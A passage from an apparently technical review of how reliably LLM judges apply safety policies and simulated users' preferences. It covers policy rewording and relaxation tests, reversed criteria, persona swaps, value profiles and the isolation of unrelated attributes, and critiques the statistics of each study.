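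Li and colleagues also shuffled the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict. DynaGuard kept its verdict 87% of the time, nearly as often as the reasoning version of Qwen (89%) and more often than the plain version (80%). There was no baseline from repeating the same prompt, so some of the changed verdicts may be due to chance. On the shuffling test alone, DynaGuard looks about as good as the best judge, even though it missed almost two thirds of the real changes to the rules. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that check images. They often recognise risky content but don't consistently revise their decision when a different policy applies.

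### Clear and ambiguous cases

Weng and colleagues separated clear cases from ambiguous ones using labels from ASSEBench, a collection of agent records that Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) assembled in *AgentAuditor*. Experts labeled each of its 1,476 safety records as safe or unsafe and flagged those that were hard to decide, for example because the harm was minor or reasonable people could differ. They then judged the flagged records again under a strict standard and a lenient one. About 260 more records count as unsafe under the strict standard.

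Weng and colleagues call a record ambiguous if its strict and lenient labels differ, and clear if they match. These differences reflect two standards rather than two people, although the paper describes them as human disagreement. The labels are useful because they don't depend on the judges being tested. If the researchers had used the judges' own uncertainty to mark ambiguous records, an unstable judge's flips could have been mistaken for reasonable responses to ambiguity.

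The excess flip rate after equivalent rewrites was about the same on clear and ambiguous records. For GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, it was between 2.7 and 3.7 points on clear records and between 3.3 and 4.0 on ambiguous ones. So borderline cases don't explain the sensitivity to wording, and these judges don't satisfy the third principle.

The labels can also be used to check for a problem that the directional ratio does not measure. A clear record has the same label under the strict and lenient standards, so its verdict should ideally not change when the policy is relaxed. But the judges changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of clear records, compared with 34% to 78% of ambiguous ones. The verdicts moved in the right direction, but the judges were barely more likely to change them on ambiguous records than on clear ones. Weng and colleagues treat this difference as a sign that the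 judges work properly. Part of the problem may be that the judges' policies differed from the experts' standards, since a very lenient policy could allow things that the experts' lenient standard would not.

Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of flips after rewriting were "unreasonable". This share includes chance flips, and its size depends on the mix of cases. For DeepSeek, 100 of the 150 labeled records were clear, and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. If flips were random, 2/3 × 3/5 = 40% of them would be unreasonable, which is close to DeepSeek's actual 43%. GPT-5.4-mini had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous records, so random flips would give 30%, compared with its actual 18%.

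The word "unreasonable" can also be misleading in individual cases. In one of the researchers' examples, an agent correctly refused an illegal request. The judge answered UNSAFE every time it was given the base policy, but SAFE when the exception came first. This flip counts as unreasonable even though the new verdict was correct.

### The larger judge

Weng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. It changed 59% of its verdicts from the strict policy to the lenient one, always toward SAFE. It changed its verdict slightly less often after an equivalent rewrite than when it got the same policy again (an excess flip rate of −0.8 points). Yet 31% of its flips were unreasonable, the same share as Claude Haiku's.

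These results are compatible because the share of a judge's flips that fall on clear records doesn't depend on how many flips it makes. A judge that flips 10 times and one that flips 1,000 times can both have 30% of their flips on clear records. GPT-5.6-sol had a repeat baseline of 6.3%, so it produced many flips by chance, and some of them fell on clear records after equivalent rewrites.

By a rough calculation, few flips occurred on clear records under equivalent rewrites. With five rewrites for each of 150 labeled records, there were 750 comparisons, and the overall flip rates imply about 46 flips. About 14 of these (31%) came from the 300 comparisons of clear records under equivalent rewrites, a flip rate of about 5%. Resending the same policy would have produced about 19 flips.

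The researchers conclude that greater capability reduces sensitivity to wording but does not remove failures of policy invariance. The first claim fits the data, though it rests on one large model. The second doesn't follow, because chance alone could account for all of that model's unreasonable flips. Its real weakness is that it disagrees with itself on about one record in sixteen at temperature zero. The remedy is to have it judge each record several times, since better policy wording would not help.

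### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their three measures into a Policy Invariance Score, or PIS:

PIS = max(0, 1 − 5 × [0.4*E* + 0.3(1 − *R*) + 0.3*U*])

Here *E* is the excess flip rate after equivalent rewrites, counted as zero if negative. The researchers chose the weights themselves and set the factor of 5 so that the worst result would score near zero. A score of at least 0.8 is "robust", 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate", 0.4 to 0.6 "fragile" and anything lower "unreliable".

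| Judge | First run | Repeated later | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.03–0.41 | 0.14–0.43 | 0.45–0.65 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.54 | not tested | not tested |

Gemini's result is a range because many of its answers were unreadable. Counting each unreadable answer after a rewrite as a flip gives the low end, and leaving those answers out gives the high end.

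The unreasonable share affects the score more than anything else. It is the only thing that lowers GPT-5.6-sol's score: 1 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.54. For GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, it accounts for almost 90% of the points lost in the first run. Because the share is so sensitive to chance, the score can rank judges in the wrong order. Under the second policy, which the researchers wrote to check their findings, Claude Haiku had an excess flip rate of only 0.5 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-5.4-mini and 4.3 for DeepSeek. Claude Haiku still got the lowest score of the three because a larger share of its few flips, nearly all of them due to chance, were on clear records.

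The score also leaves out how many verdicts change between the strict and lenient policies. A judge could nearly ignore the policy and still get a perfect score. If its verdicts never change when the policy is reworded, and only two out of 200 change when the policy becomes lenient, both to SAFE, then its *E* and *U* are zero and its *R* is 1. The researchers explain why a judge that ignores the policy must not pass, and they say that a high ratio should come with a high flip rate, but their formula doesn't require this.

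They also highlight that the scores range from 0.70 down to 0.03, a more than 20-fold difference. Most of that difference comes from the factor of 5. Without it, the two scores would be 0.94 and 0.81.

The Judge Card, the reporting form that goes with the score, is more useful. It lists the excess flip rate for each type of rewrite, the number of flips in each direction and the repeat baseline separately. It also records the policy, the model version, the date and the number of unreadable answers. DeepSeek's results show why those details are necessary. It scored 0.28 in the first run and 0.66 under the second policy, the highest score of the four judges. For a simulated stakeholder, a card like this would have to specify the exact preference description.

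### From a policy to a person's values

Five of the six dimensions of equivalence apply fairly well to a preference description. For the resident who cares about quiet, a tester can ask whether a rewrite preserves how much quiet matters, what counts as noise, how much noise is too much, whether there are exceptions such as weekends, and which plan the resident would choose if nobody knew how loud the bar would be. Replacing "quiet" with "a home without noise" might change how much noise is too much, since the new wording could allow less. The sixth dimension, who has to justify themselves, has no obvious counterpart.

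Relaxing a policy has a known effect on every record, but changing a person's values often doesn't. If the resident starts to care about rent instead of quiet, we can't infer which of two plans they should prefer when the plans differ only in their gardens. One solution is to change only the strength of the preference and use pairs in which the quieter plan costs more. If "needs quiet" becomes "would like quiet", verdicts should move only toward the cheaper plan. The description should not include advice for doubtful cases, because the judge could pass the test by following it.

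A tester can work out which verdicts should change by borrowing a method from *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which annotators graded each text on a five-level scale from benign to extreme. A strict platform allows only the first level, a moderate one the first two and a loose one the first three, so a single grade determines the right verdict under all three policies. People could grade building plans for noise in the same way, and the tester would then know the right verdict on each plan for a resident who tolerates noise up to level two.

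Ding and colleagues found that GPT-5, given a written rubric for each level of strictness, had an F1 score over 8% lower at its worst level than at its best. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts a judge catches with the share of the texts it flags that are unsafe. It tends to fall when unsafe texts are rarer, and they made up half of the test under the strict standard but only a quarter under the loose one. A judge that misclassified 10% of safe texts and 10% of unsafe texts under both standards would score 0.90 under the strict one and 0.82 under the loose one, so the drop alone doesn't show that GPT-5 applied one standard worse than another. Comparing error rates separately for safe and unsafe texts removes the effect of how common unsafe texts are.

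Ambiguous cases are harder to mark, because nobody has labeled a resident's choices under a strict and a lenient standard. Several people could read the same description and choose on the resident's behalf. If they split, the description probably leaves the case open. Asking several tenants what they themselves want would not work, since they may disagree because their values differ, even if each is quite certain. A single reader could also choose twice, first giving quiet as much weight as the description allows and then as little. If both readings lead to plan A, the case is clear, and a judge that switches to plan B after a rewording has made a mistake in at least one of its two verdicts.

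## Judges given reversed criteria or another person's preferences

Relaxing a safety policy, as Weng and colleagues did, should change only some of a judge's verdicts. Reversing a criterion allows a stricter test, because a judge that decides whether an answer meets the criterion should then flip every verdict.

### A criterion and its opposite

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* tested reversed criteria on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Two small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, supplied answers to 1,000 conversations. Another small model, Mistral 7B, rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then assessed the same answer under both versions.

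| Answers from | Verdict flipped | "Met" both times | "Not met" both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 16.8% | 0.8% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2% | 3.1% | 64.7% |

The judge mostly rejected the answer under both versions. Only about 9% of its verdicts on Gemma's answers were "met". If the two verdicts in each pair were unrelated, at that rate they would differ in 2 × 0.092 × 0.908 = 17% of pairs. The same calculation gives 31% for Llama's answers. So reversing the criterion produced about as many flips as unrelated verdicts would. The researchers also count a flip in either direction as an expected reversal, so some flips may have gone from one wrong verdict to another.

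A judge can be correct to reject an answer under both the original and the reversed criterion, though, because a criterion can have more than one opposite. The opposite of "recommends seeing a doctor" could be "does not recommend seeing a doctor" or "advises against seeing a doctor". An answer that never mentions doctors meets the first but fails the second, just as it fails the original. Someone checking reversals by hand could easily accept the second kind, since it does look like a reversal. The preference of the resident who cares most about quiet can also be reversed in two ways. "Does not care about quiet" leaves the choice of plan open, while "enjoys noise" favours the flats above the bar.

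The team also kept the criterion fixed and reversed the answer. Mistral wrote one answer to meet the criterion and one to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The judge's verdicts differed in the right direction in 37.7% of pairs, differed in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and were the same in 44.4% (the paper's text gives 39.6%, but its counts add up to 44.4%). Coin tosses would give 25%, 25% and 50%. Since each pair has one good and one bad answer, Qwen was right about 60% of the time, if Mistral's answers met or violated the criterion as intended. This judge evidently struggled with the task itself, so its failure to follow reversed criteria may be weak evidence about better judges. It also ran at temperature 1, and the researchers report no baseline from repeated runs.

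The reversal tests followed up on the finding that a classifier could predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. The judge might have hardly used the answers, or the classifier might have learned which criteria are hard for weak models to meet. The reversal tests were meant to separate these explanations, but the judge is so noisy that they do so only partly.

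### Newer models given reversals

Newer judges seem to follow reversed instructions much better. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the rating scale instead of the criterion. Normally 5 meant "excellent" and 1 the worst rating, and in the reversed version 1 meant "excellent". The researchers converted each reversed score *s* back with 6 − *s* and compared it with the normal one. The meaning stays the same but the number has to change, so a judge that ignores the edited text fails, unlike in an ordinary paraphrase test. (It gets away with this only when it gives a 3, which is the same on both scales.)

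When judges rated a set of summaries on a reversed scale and their scores were converted back, GPT-5.4's matched its normal scores 81.9% of the time and Gemma 4 31B's matched 80.8%. Repeating the same prompt produced matching scores 86.2% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 97.7% for Gemma, so the reversal lowered agreement by about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 17 for Gemma. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the drop was more than 2 points in 30 of 35 cases. These judges could mostly follow a reversed scale, but the usual meaning of the numbers still influenced their ratings.

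Models can also change which values they express. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), researchers told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to favour one of ten values when values conflicted. The chosen value became the most strongly expressed in all 20 combinations of model and value, even for power and hedonism, which the models did not favour by default. The study measured values in the models' own responses, so it shows that current models can follow a stated value, but not whether they would judge correctly for someone who holds it.

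Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, tested personas with opposite traits. MatrAIx is a system that tries out products on simulated users, each made up of a model and a list of traits. For each of ten traits, such as politeness or emoji use, five personas had the trait and five had its opposite. Each persona acted in four settings (a survey, a chatbot conversation, a website and an app), for a total of 400 trials. A trial succeeded if Claude Opus 4.8, as judge, found the assigned behavior in the record.

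An agent that ignored its persona would succeed in at most about half of the trials, because behavior that fits one group of personas is wrong for the opposite group. Agents using Opus 4.8 succeeded in 91.5% of trials, and those using GPT-5.6-sol in 79.2%. Some of this gap could come from Opus judging its own behavior more favorably, and no people checked its verdicts.

The failures were concentrated in a few traits. In the app setting, none of the five Opus personas meant to be impolite was impolite. GPT-5.6-sol never produced a long-winded persona in 20 attempts. If the researchers had tested only polite or only concise personas, both models would have seemed to follow the description when they were just writing in their usual style. All ten traits concern style rather than values, but the same problem could arise when a simulated stakeholder wants something the model normally avoids.

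### Another person's examples

A judge that ignores the preference description can pass any paraphrase test, but it can't pass a swap test, in which the tester replaces one person's description with another's. Suppose the tester replaces the description of a retired tenant who wants quiet with that of a student who wants low rent. If the judge still picks the quieter, more expensive plan every time, it isn't using the stated preferences. If the real tenant has also chosen between some plans, the tester can check whether the tenant's own description predicts those choices better than the student's does. A paraphrase test can't show this because it only compares the judge's answers with each other.

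He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaJudge*, ran such a swap with real people. They had 32 professional annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers and choose the more helpful or more harmless one, or "neutral". The annotators made 4,200 judgments, 100 from each of 21 people per task. They also watched replays of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud. To simulate a person, the researchers gave a model one to eight of that person's past judgments, with or without the explanations, and asked it to predict others. They used four models, all now old.

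| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight of the person's examples with explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |
| Average of all setups, the person's own examples | 47.7% | 51.5% |
| Average of all setups, another person's examples | 45.0% | 47.1% |

The best setup gained 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness, but still got more than four in ten judgments wrong. The researchers tried 64 setups, and after correcting for that many comparisons, only three gains on harmlessness and none on helpfulness remained significant.

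The last two rows show the results of the swap test. On their conference poster, He and colleagues write that examples from a different person "help far less". That is fair in relative terms, because the models averaged 45.2% and 49.6% with no examples, and another person's examples didn't improve on that average. In absolute terms, the person's own examples were only 2.8 and 4.4 points better than another person's. Both differences are statistically significant, and they are the study's best evidence that the models learned something about individuals.

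As a further sign of this, the researchers report that the advantage is absent with one example and grows with more. Their results show this pattern for harmlessness, where the advantage rose from −0.2 points with one example to 4.1 with eight, but not for helpfulness, where it was already 4.0 points with one example and 4.2 with eight. Part of the helpfulness advantage may come from how the researchers simulated two annotators who rarely chose "neutral". They removed that option for these two, which gave the model information about them that wasn't in the examples.

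He and colleagues also looked at the roughly one in five judgments where a person disagreed with the majority of the three annotators who saw the pair. The models got 36.7% of these right on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. The researchers compare this with always predicting the majority's choice, which by definition gets none of them right. But guessing randomly among three options would get 33.3% right, so the models hardly did better than chance on the judgments where individual preferences matter most.

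Another simple method, always predicting each person's own most common answer, was right 50.2% of the time on harmlessness and 46.4% on helpfulness. The models were right 49.0% and 52.7% of the time on the same items, and neither difference was clearly more than chance. One problem was that the models seldom chose "neutral". People chose it for 44% of the harmlessness pairs, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it for only 2% without examples and 16% with them. A simulated resident with this tendency would report a preference between plans when the real resident has none.

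### Another person's description

A description of a person's values is easier to read and edit than a set of their past judgments. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to turn some of a person's ratings, for example of how toxic various comments were, into a short description of the values that might explain them. They trained a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, to predict people's other ratings from such descriptions, then tested it on people who were not in the training data.

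They measured how much a description helps by the average loss *L*, which is −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual rating. Lower is better. The share of useful information that survives the conversion from examples to a description is

(*L*(no information) − *L*(description)) / (*L*(no information) − *L*(examples))

On all four of the larger datasets, the descriptions captured over 70% of what the model could learn from the examples. This does not mean that the model predicted 70% of ratings correctly. The descriptions also predicted ratings better than demographic details did, except in a political survey, where knowing people's party affiliation helped a lot.

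To test whether the content of the descriptions mattered, Sorensen and colleagues ran a model on each item with 100 different descriptions and picked the two that led to the most different predictions. When asked whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral, the model gave "moral" a probability of 92% with a description that stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" 94% with one that put the collective good first. The researchers then showed Gemini both descriptions and both predictions for each item and asked it to match them. It did so correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

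When the predictions changed a lot, they usually changed in a direction that made sense. The researchers picked the pairs with the largest changes, so the test can't show how often changing the values changes the prediction. Gemini, which did the matching, may also share the smaller model's assumptions about what people with certain values think. The ratings from real people are stronger evidence here, because a false assumption shared by both models wouldn't help much in predicting them.

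A description can also explain someone's past choices and still be wrong. The researchers warn that several sets of values may fit the same ratings. If a resident has turned down every plan with a bar, the encoder could write "wants quiet" or "dislikes alcohol", which lead to opposite verdicts on a plan with a noisy playground.

Judges may also fail to find the relevant preference in a long description. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), models had to choose the response that suited a user's values and preferred style. The best models were right less than 75% of the time with the user's full profile, but more than 99% with only the relevant preferences. Similarly, He and colleagues found that adding records of each annotator's clicks and scrolling to the examples lowered average accuracy on harmlessness from 48.9% to 45.7%. A judge that passes a swap test with a one-sentence description could therefore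 fail with a two-page persona, so the test should use the description the judge will get in practice. It should also include some choices unrelated to the swapped values, since the edit may change the judge's answers on those too.

### The right direction, but the wrong size

*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes checks that need few or no human answers. Nine models rated how harmful 160 claims would be to specific groups, on a six-point scale, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person. One check compares the gap between simulated men and women with what people who know the subject would expect. There should be no gap for claims like "A circle is round", and a clear one for claims about abortion. The researchers also collected about 1,600 human ratings. The table shows women's average rating minus men's, with the human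 gaps calculated from the reported differences between models and people.

| Rater | Harmless test claims | Abortion claims |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | −0.1 |

None of the nine models met both expectations, although some missed narrowly. GPT-4.1's gap on the harmless claims was statistically significant but only 0.12 points. On abortion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 both moved in the right direction, so both would pass a test of direction alone. But GPT-3.5's gap was almost twice as large as the gap among people, while GPT-4.1's was less than a quarter as large. GPT-3.5 also produced a spurious gap for circles. The newer models' gaps on the divisive topics were generally too small.

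The other check is for logical consistency. If men's average rating is 2 and women's is 4, the average for both together can't be 5. It has to satisfy

μ(average) = *q* μ(men) + (1 − *q*) μ(women)

for some share of men *q* between 0 and 1. The weak version of the test allows a different *q* for each claim, and the strong version requires the same *q* for all claims on a topic. Across 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, only 12 passed the weak test when it had to hold for 80% of claims, and 19 passed the strong test.

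Models whose ratings differ little between the male and female personas will often fail the weak test by chance. Suppose a model's average ratings for the three personas differ only through random variation. Each persona is then equally likely to be in the middle, so the "average person" will fall between the other two on only about a third of claims. Several of the newer models had almost no gender gap on abortion, so some of their failures may be due to chance rather than bad logic. A tester could avoid this problem by allowing a margin the size of the variation between repeats.

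Passing the checks would not make the verdicts right either. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims, after which it met all the expectations about gaps but did worse on the weak consistency test. Even a model with perfect group averages could be wrong about most individuals. If it gives every simulated woman the average woman's rating, it will misjudge every woman whose own rating differs.

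### Checking against the actual person

Different models can also draw different conclusions from the same description. Li and colleagues gave about 1,000 personas to three models and had them choose a subscription for a note-taking product. The share that picked a paid plan was 23% with Claude Opus 4.8, 76% with GPT-5.5 and 94% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Across 88 questions from the study's tasks, typical agreement between two models playing the same persona was no better than chance. A technical fault may have affected some runs, since GPT-5.5 and Opus reported the persona's correct age group only as often as random guessing would, while Haiku reported it correctly every time. Even so, the models can't all be right about the same customer, and nothing in the descriptions shows which one is.

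Only the stakeholder's own verdicts can show whether the judge follows that person's preferences. The housing association could collect the resident's choices between some pairs of plans, withhold them from the judge, and test four ways of predicting them. Three would use the judge, with the resident's description, another tenant's description, or no description, and the fourth would always predict the resident's most common choice. The other tenant should be similar in age, job and household but want something different. If the association swaps a retired tenant for a student, a judge can do well using only the stereotypes that retired people want quiet and students want low rent. Those stereotypes can't distinguish between two retired tenants, one of whom loves living above a bar.

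The association should also ask the resident about some pairs twice. Because He and colleagues did not retest their annotators, it's hard to say how good 58% is. A retest gives only a rough estimate of the best score a judge could get. Suppose the resident has a firm preference in every pair but marks the wrong plan 10% of the time. The resident's two sets of answers will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, while a judge that always picks the plan the resident prefers will match 90% of the answers in either set.

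One person's answers also leave a lot of uncertainty about a judge's accuracy. With 60 pairs, the number that He and colleagues held back for each annotator, a judge that is right 55% of the time has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 60), or 6.4 percentage points. An advantage of three or four points over another tenant's description would be too small to detect for a single resident. It showed up in their study because they averaged over 21 people.

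## Simulated users whose unrelated choices change

A judge can follow an edited description correctly and still change verdicts that the edit shouldn't affect. Suppose the housing association changes the simulated resident's main concern from quiet to low rent, and the resident also picks a different colour for the front door. The edit seems to have changed more than one preference, so the association can't be sure that a new verdict on the building plans is due to rent.

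Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested simulated users for this problem in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They define selective control as the ability to change one attribute of a user so that the choices that depend on it change and the others don't.

### Phone cases and sales regions

In one of their questions, the user chooses between two phone cases with the same price, fit and grip, one vivid tangerine and the other muted pewter. In another, the user chooses between a sales region with variable sales and one with stable sales, where the expected sales are the same. The researchers then change the user from preferring variable outcomes to preferring stable ones. Whether an edit is irrelevant depends on what the judge is deciding, so this is a value-changing edit for the sales regions but looks irrelevant for the phone cases.

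The description comes in three versions:

- **Unstated:** it gives only the user's attitude to risk.
- **Stated:** it adds a colour preference, such as "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes."
- **Declared absent:** it adds "The user has no consistent leaning in colour saturation."

If the description states a colour preference, a model can pass the test just by picking that colour. Stating that the user has no colour preference removes this shortcut. The model could then pick the tangerine case every time, rather than half the time, and still pass, as long as it would do the same for a more cautious user who also has no preference.

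### Measuring the shift

The researchers measure how far a choice shifts with the total variation distance. If *p*ₖ is the probability of option *k* for the user who likes risk, and *q*ₖ the probability for the cautious user, the distance is

TV = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

Suppose the model picks the tangerine case with probability 0.80 for the first user and 0.35 for the second. The probabilities for the pewter case are then 0.20 and 0.65, so TV = ½(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45. With two options, the distance is the difference between the two users' probabilities for either one. Ren and colleagues count a choice as shifted if the distance is above 0.15.

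This measure differs from a flip rate. It counts a fall from 0.95 to 0.75 as a shift, even though the tangerine case is still the likelier choice, but it doesn't count a fall from 0.52 to 0.48, which changes the likelier choice. It also needs almost no correction for chance here, because the researchers ran the models themselves and could read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers.

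A model that ignored the description would show no shift, so the researchers also measure the target effect, which is how much more likely the user is to choose the variable sales region after becoming fond of risk. Target retention is this effect with the added sentence about colour divided by the effect without it. If the effect is 0.90 without the sentence and 0.45 with it, retention is 0.5. The researchers require retention of at least 0.90.

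### The neutrality gap

The main test used five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Half of the questions paired attitude to risk with colour, and the other half paired patience with a taste for devices that make sounds. The first three numeric columns show how many of the 477 test cases shifted.

| Model | Strong preference stated | Mild preference stated* | No preference declared | Likelier option reversed, no preference declared |
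|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.3% | 2.7% | 37.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 3.8% | 52.0% | 48.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0% | 7.3% | 59.7% | 34.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 1.7% | 5.2% | 60.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.7% | 13.4% | 76.3% | 62.1% |

*For vivid colours or audible sounds, the direction with more shifts.

Ren and colleagues use the term "neutrality gap" for the difference between a stated preference and a declared lack of one. The last column shows that in a quarter to three fifths of cases, the change in probability would have reversed the choice of a model that always gave its more likely answer.

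The prompts for four of the models included a statement that the description was directly relevant to the question, which is an odd thing to add when testing whether a model ignores an irrelevant attribute. The statement can't explain the gap, though, because between 45% and 72% of cases still shifted without any such statement.

The test is also smaller than the figure of 477 suggests, because the cases reuse 40 questions with different scoring values that the models never see. The researchers therefore wrote 160 new questions and found the same result. With no stated preference, choices changed on 51% to 81% of the new questions, but with one, they changed in at most one of 320 comparisons per model.

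The new questions also show that some attributes are much harder to separate than others. Attitude to risk affected the choice between vivid and muted colours on all 40 questions in every model. When the choice was between equally vivid reds and blues, attitude to risk affected none of the 40 in OLMo 2 but 39 in Gemma 2. A tester who asked OLMo 2 only about red and blue would have concluded that it had no problem.

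Part of the gap is a ceiling effect. The log-odds of the vivid case are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the muted one. Let *α* be the average log-odds for the two users, and let *η* be how far each user's attitude to risk moves the log-odds from that average. Then

TV = |σ(*α* + *η*) − σ(*α* − *η*)|

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds back into a probability. With *α* = 0 and *η* = 1.5, the two probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, a shift of 0.64. If a strong stated preference raises *α* to 6, they become 0.999 and 0.989, a shift of 0.01. The influence of risk is as strong as before, but there is no room left for it to show.

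The influence itself also shrank in the experiment. Compared with its size when the description didn't mention colour, the median *η* fell to 3% to 14% when the description stated a strong preference, and to 37% to 87% when it declared no preference. So the gap is real, but a test that uses only strong preferences will make a judge look better at separating attributes than it is.

Target retention was close to 1 in every model when the description declared no preference, so the models still responded to attitude to risk where they should. Stating a preference sometimes lowered retention more. When the user strongly preferred muted colours or quiet devices, retention fell to 0.82 in Qwen3 and, on the new questions, to 0.77 in OLMo 2. A user who likes both risk and muted colours apparently became less willing to take on variable sales. This problem was visible only in the sales questions, because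 the phone case answers looked perfectly stable.

### Colour labels on investment funds

Such shifts can distort the effect an experimenter wants to measure. Ren and colleagues had the same five models choose between a volatile fund and a stable one in 60 investment questions. The user had no colour preference, and the researchers told the models that the funds' brochure colours were random. The effect of risk attitude is the probability that a risk-loving user picks the volatile fund minus the probability that a cautious user does.

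This effect averaged 0.950 when the volatile fund had the vivid brochure and the stable fund the muted one. Swapping the colours reduced it to 0.695, a drop of 25.5 percentage points. The models identified the more volatile fund 99% of the time, so they had not misunderstood the funds. Three of the five models accounted for the drop, and the other two showed almost no change or a slight one in the other direction.

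Averaging over both colour arrangements, the usual remedy for this kind of bias, worked only partly. In four of the models, the averaged effect was still less than 90% of the effect without colours. It would be safer to leave the colours out. A housing association would have a similar problem if plan A came with a colourful drawing and plan B with a grey one.

### A fair guess or an error?

When the description doesn't mention colour, a shift needn't be a mistake. If people who like risk also tend to like vivid colours, a judge who knows only that someone likes risk should choose the tangerine case more often. Let *r* be the user's attitude to risk and *c* the user's colour preference. Then

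P(vivid | *r*) = Σ P(vivid | *c*, *r*) P(*c* | *r*)

where the sum runs over the possible colour preferences. As long as *c* is unknown, *r* can reasonably affect the answer through P(*c* | *r*), the guess about what colours such a person likes. Once the description gives *c*, there is nothing left to guess. If the choice of phone case depends only on colour preference, *r* should no longer matter. This is also true when the description gives *c* as "no preference", which is why the same shift can be fair before the declaration and wrong after it.

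Two further experiments by Ren and colleagues suggest that the models do make this kind of guess. The first replaced "risk-seeking" with an invented trait, DAX-7, explained only through examples of people choosing variable outcomes. The invented trait influenced unrelated style choices as strongly as the ordinary label did. The second put 16 examples of other users in the prompt. When the examples reversed the usual association between the two attributes, the average shift reversed too, although only slightly in Gemma 2.

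The shift in phone case choice depends on what the risk description means and what the model associates with it. A paraphrase test would probably miss this, because a faithful rewording of the description would change the choice in the same way. The association may still be a stereotype, since the researchers didn't check whether real people who like risk prefer vivid phone cases.

When the researchers told Qwen3 and Mistral more explicitly that the user is indifferent between the two kinds of finish, the average shift on the colour questions was about 0.9 in both models. That is an almost complete reversal, which is hard to reconcile with indifference. A person with no preference still has to take one of the cases, though, and a bold person might choose the brighter one. The original wording, "no consistent leaning", could also describe someone who likes vivid colours on some days and muted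 ones on others. With that wording, the average shift in Mistral was only 0.62, so the size of the shift also depends on how the description expresses the lack of preference.

This defence is harder to make for another test, in which the researchers added a rule that the user takes the first-listed option when two options differ only in colour saturation. The right answer is then the same for bold and cautious users, so any shift between them is an error however the description is read. The average shift fell to 0.49 in Qwen3 and 0.28 in Mistral, but 18 of the 20 questions still shifted in Qwen3 and 16 in Mistral.

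### The same problem with prices

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) explains such shifts in terms of causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from associations. A prompt that gives a product's price as $8 could be read as a question about what a customer would do if an experimenter set that price, or about what customers do in places where the price happens to be $8. In the second case, the price is also evidence about the shop, its customers and the other products on the shelf. LLMs learn mostly from records of ordinary life, where prices vary along with these other factors, so they may answer the second question when the experimenter meant the first.

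One test used GPT-4o-mini to simulate customers for 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the normal level. When a product's price was raised, the model also filled in higher figures for what the customer had paid last time and what a competing product cost, which may make the higher price look less like a bad deal. Among about 1,000 real people, willingness to buy fell as the price rose, whereas the model's simulated demand first rose and then fell.

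An edit to a stakeholder's values could have the same side effect. If "cares most about quiet" becomes "cares most about low rent", the model may also assume that the resident is younger or has less money. Stating the resident's age and income in both versions could prevent this, but Gui and Toubia found that added details can attract too much attention. When the prompt gave a competing product's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers often don't compare. In another test, as the researchers increased the number of personal characteristics from 14 to 30, the model's predictions first became more accurate and then less so.

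Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment, including that the price was random. This reduced prediction errors in every model they tested, by between 1% and over 60%. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers' choices, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Asking questions whose answers should stay the same

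Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, turn this argument into a test. They show a simulated user one of two messages, then ask about something the message couldn't change, such as the user's race. Epidemiologists call such a question a negative control. If the answers differ between the two messages, the model is no longer simulating the same person in both. The researchers call this change user drift.

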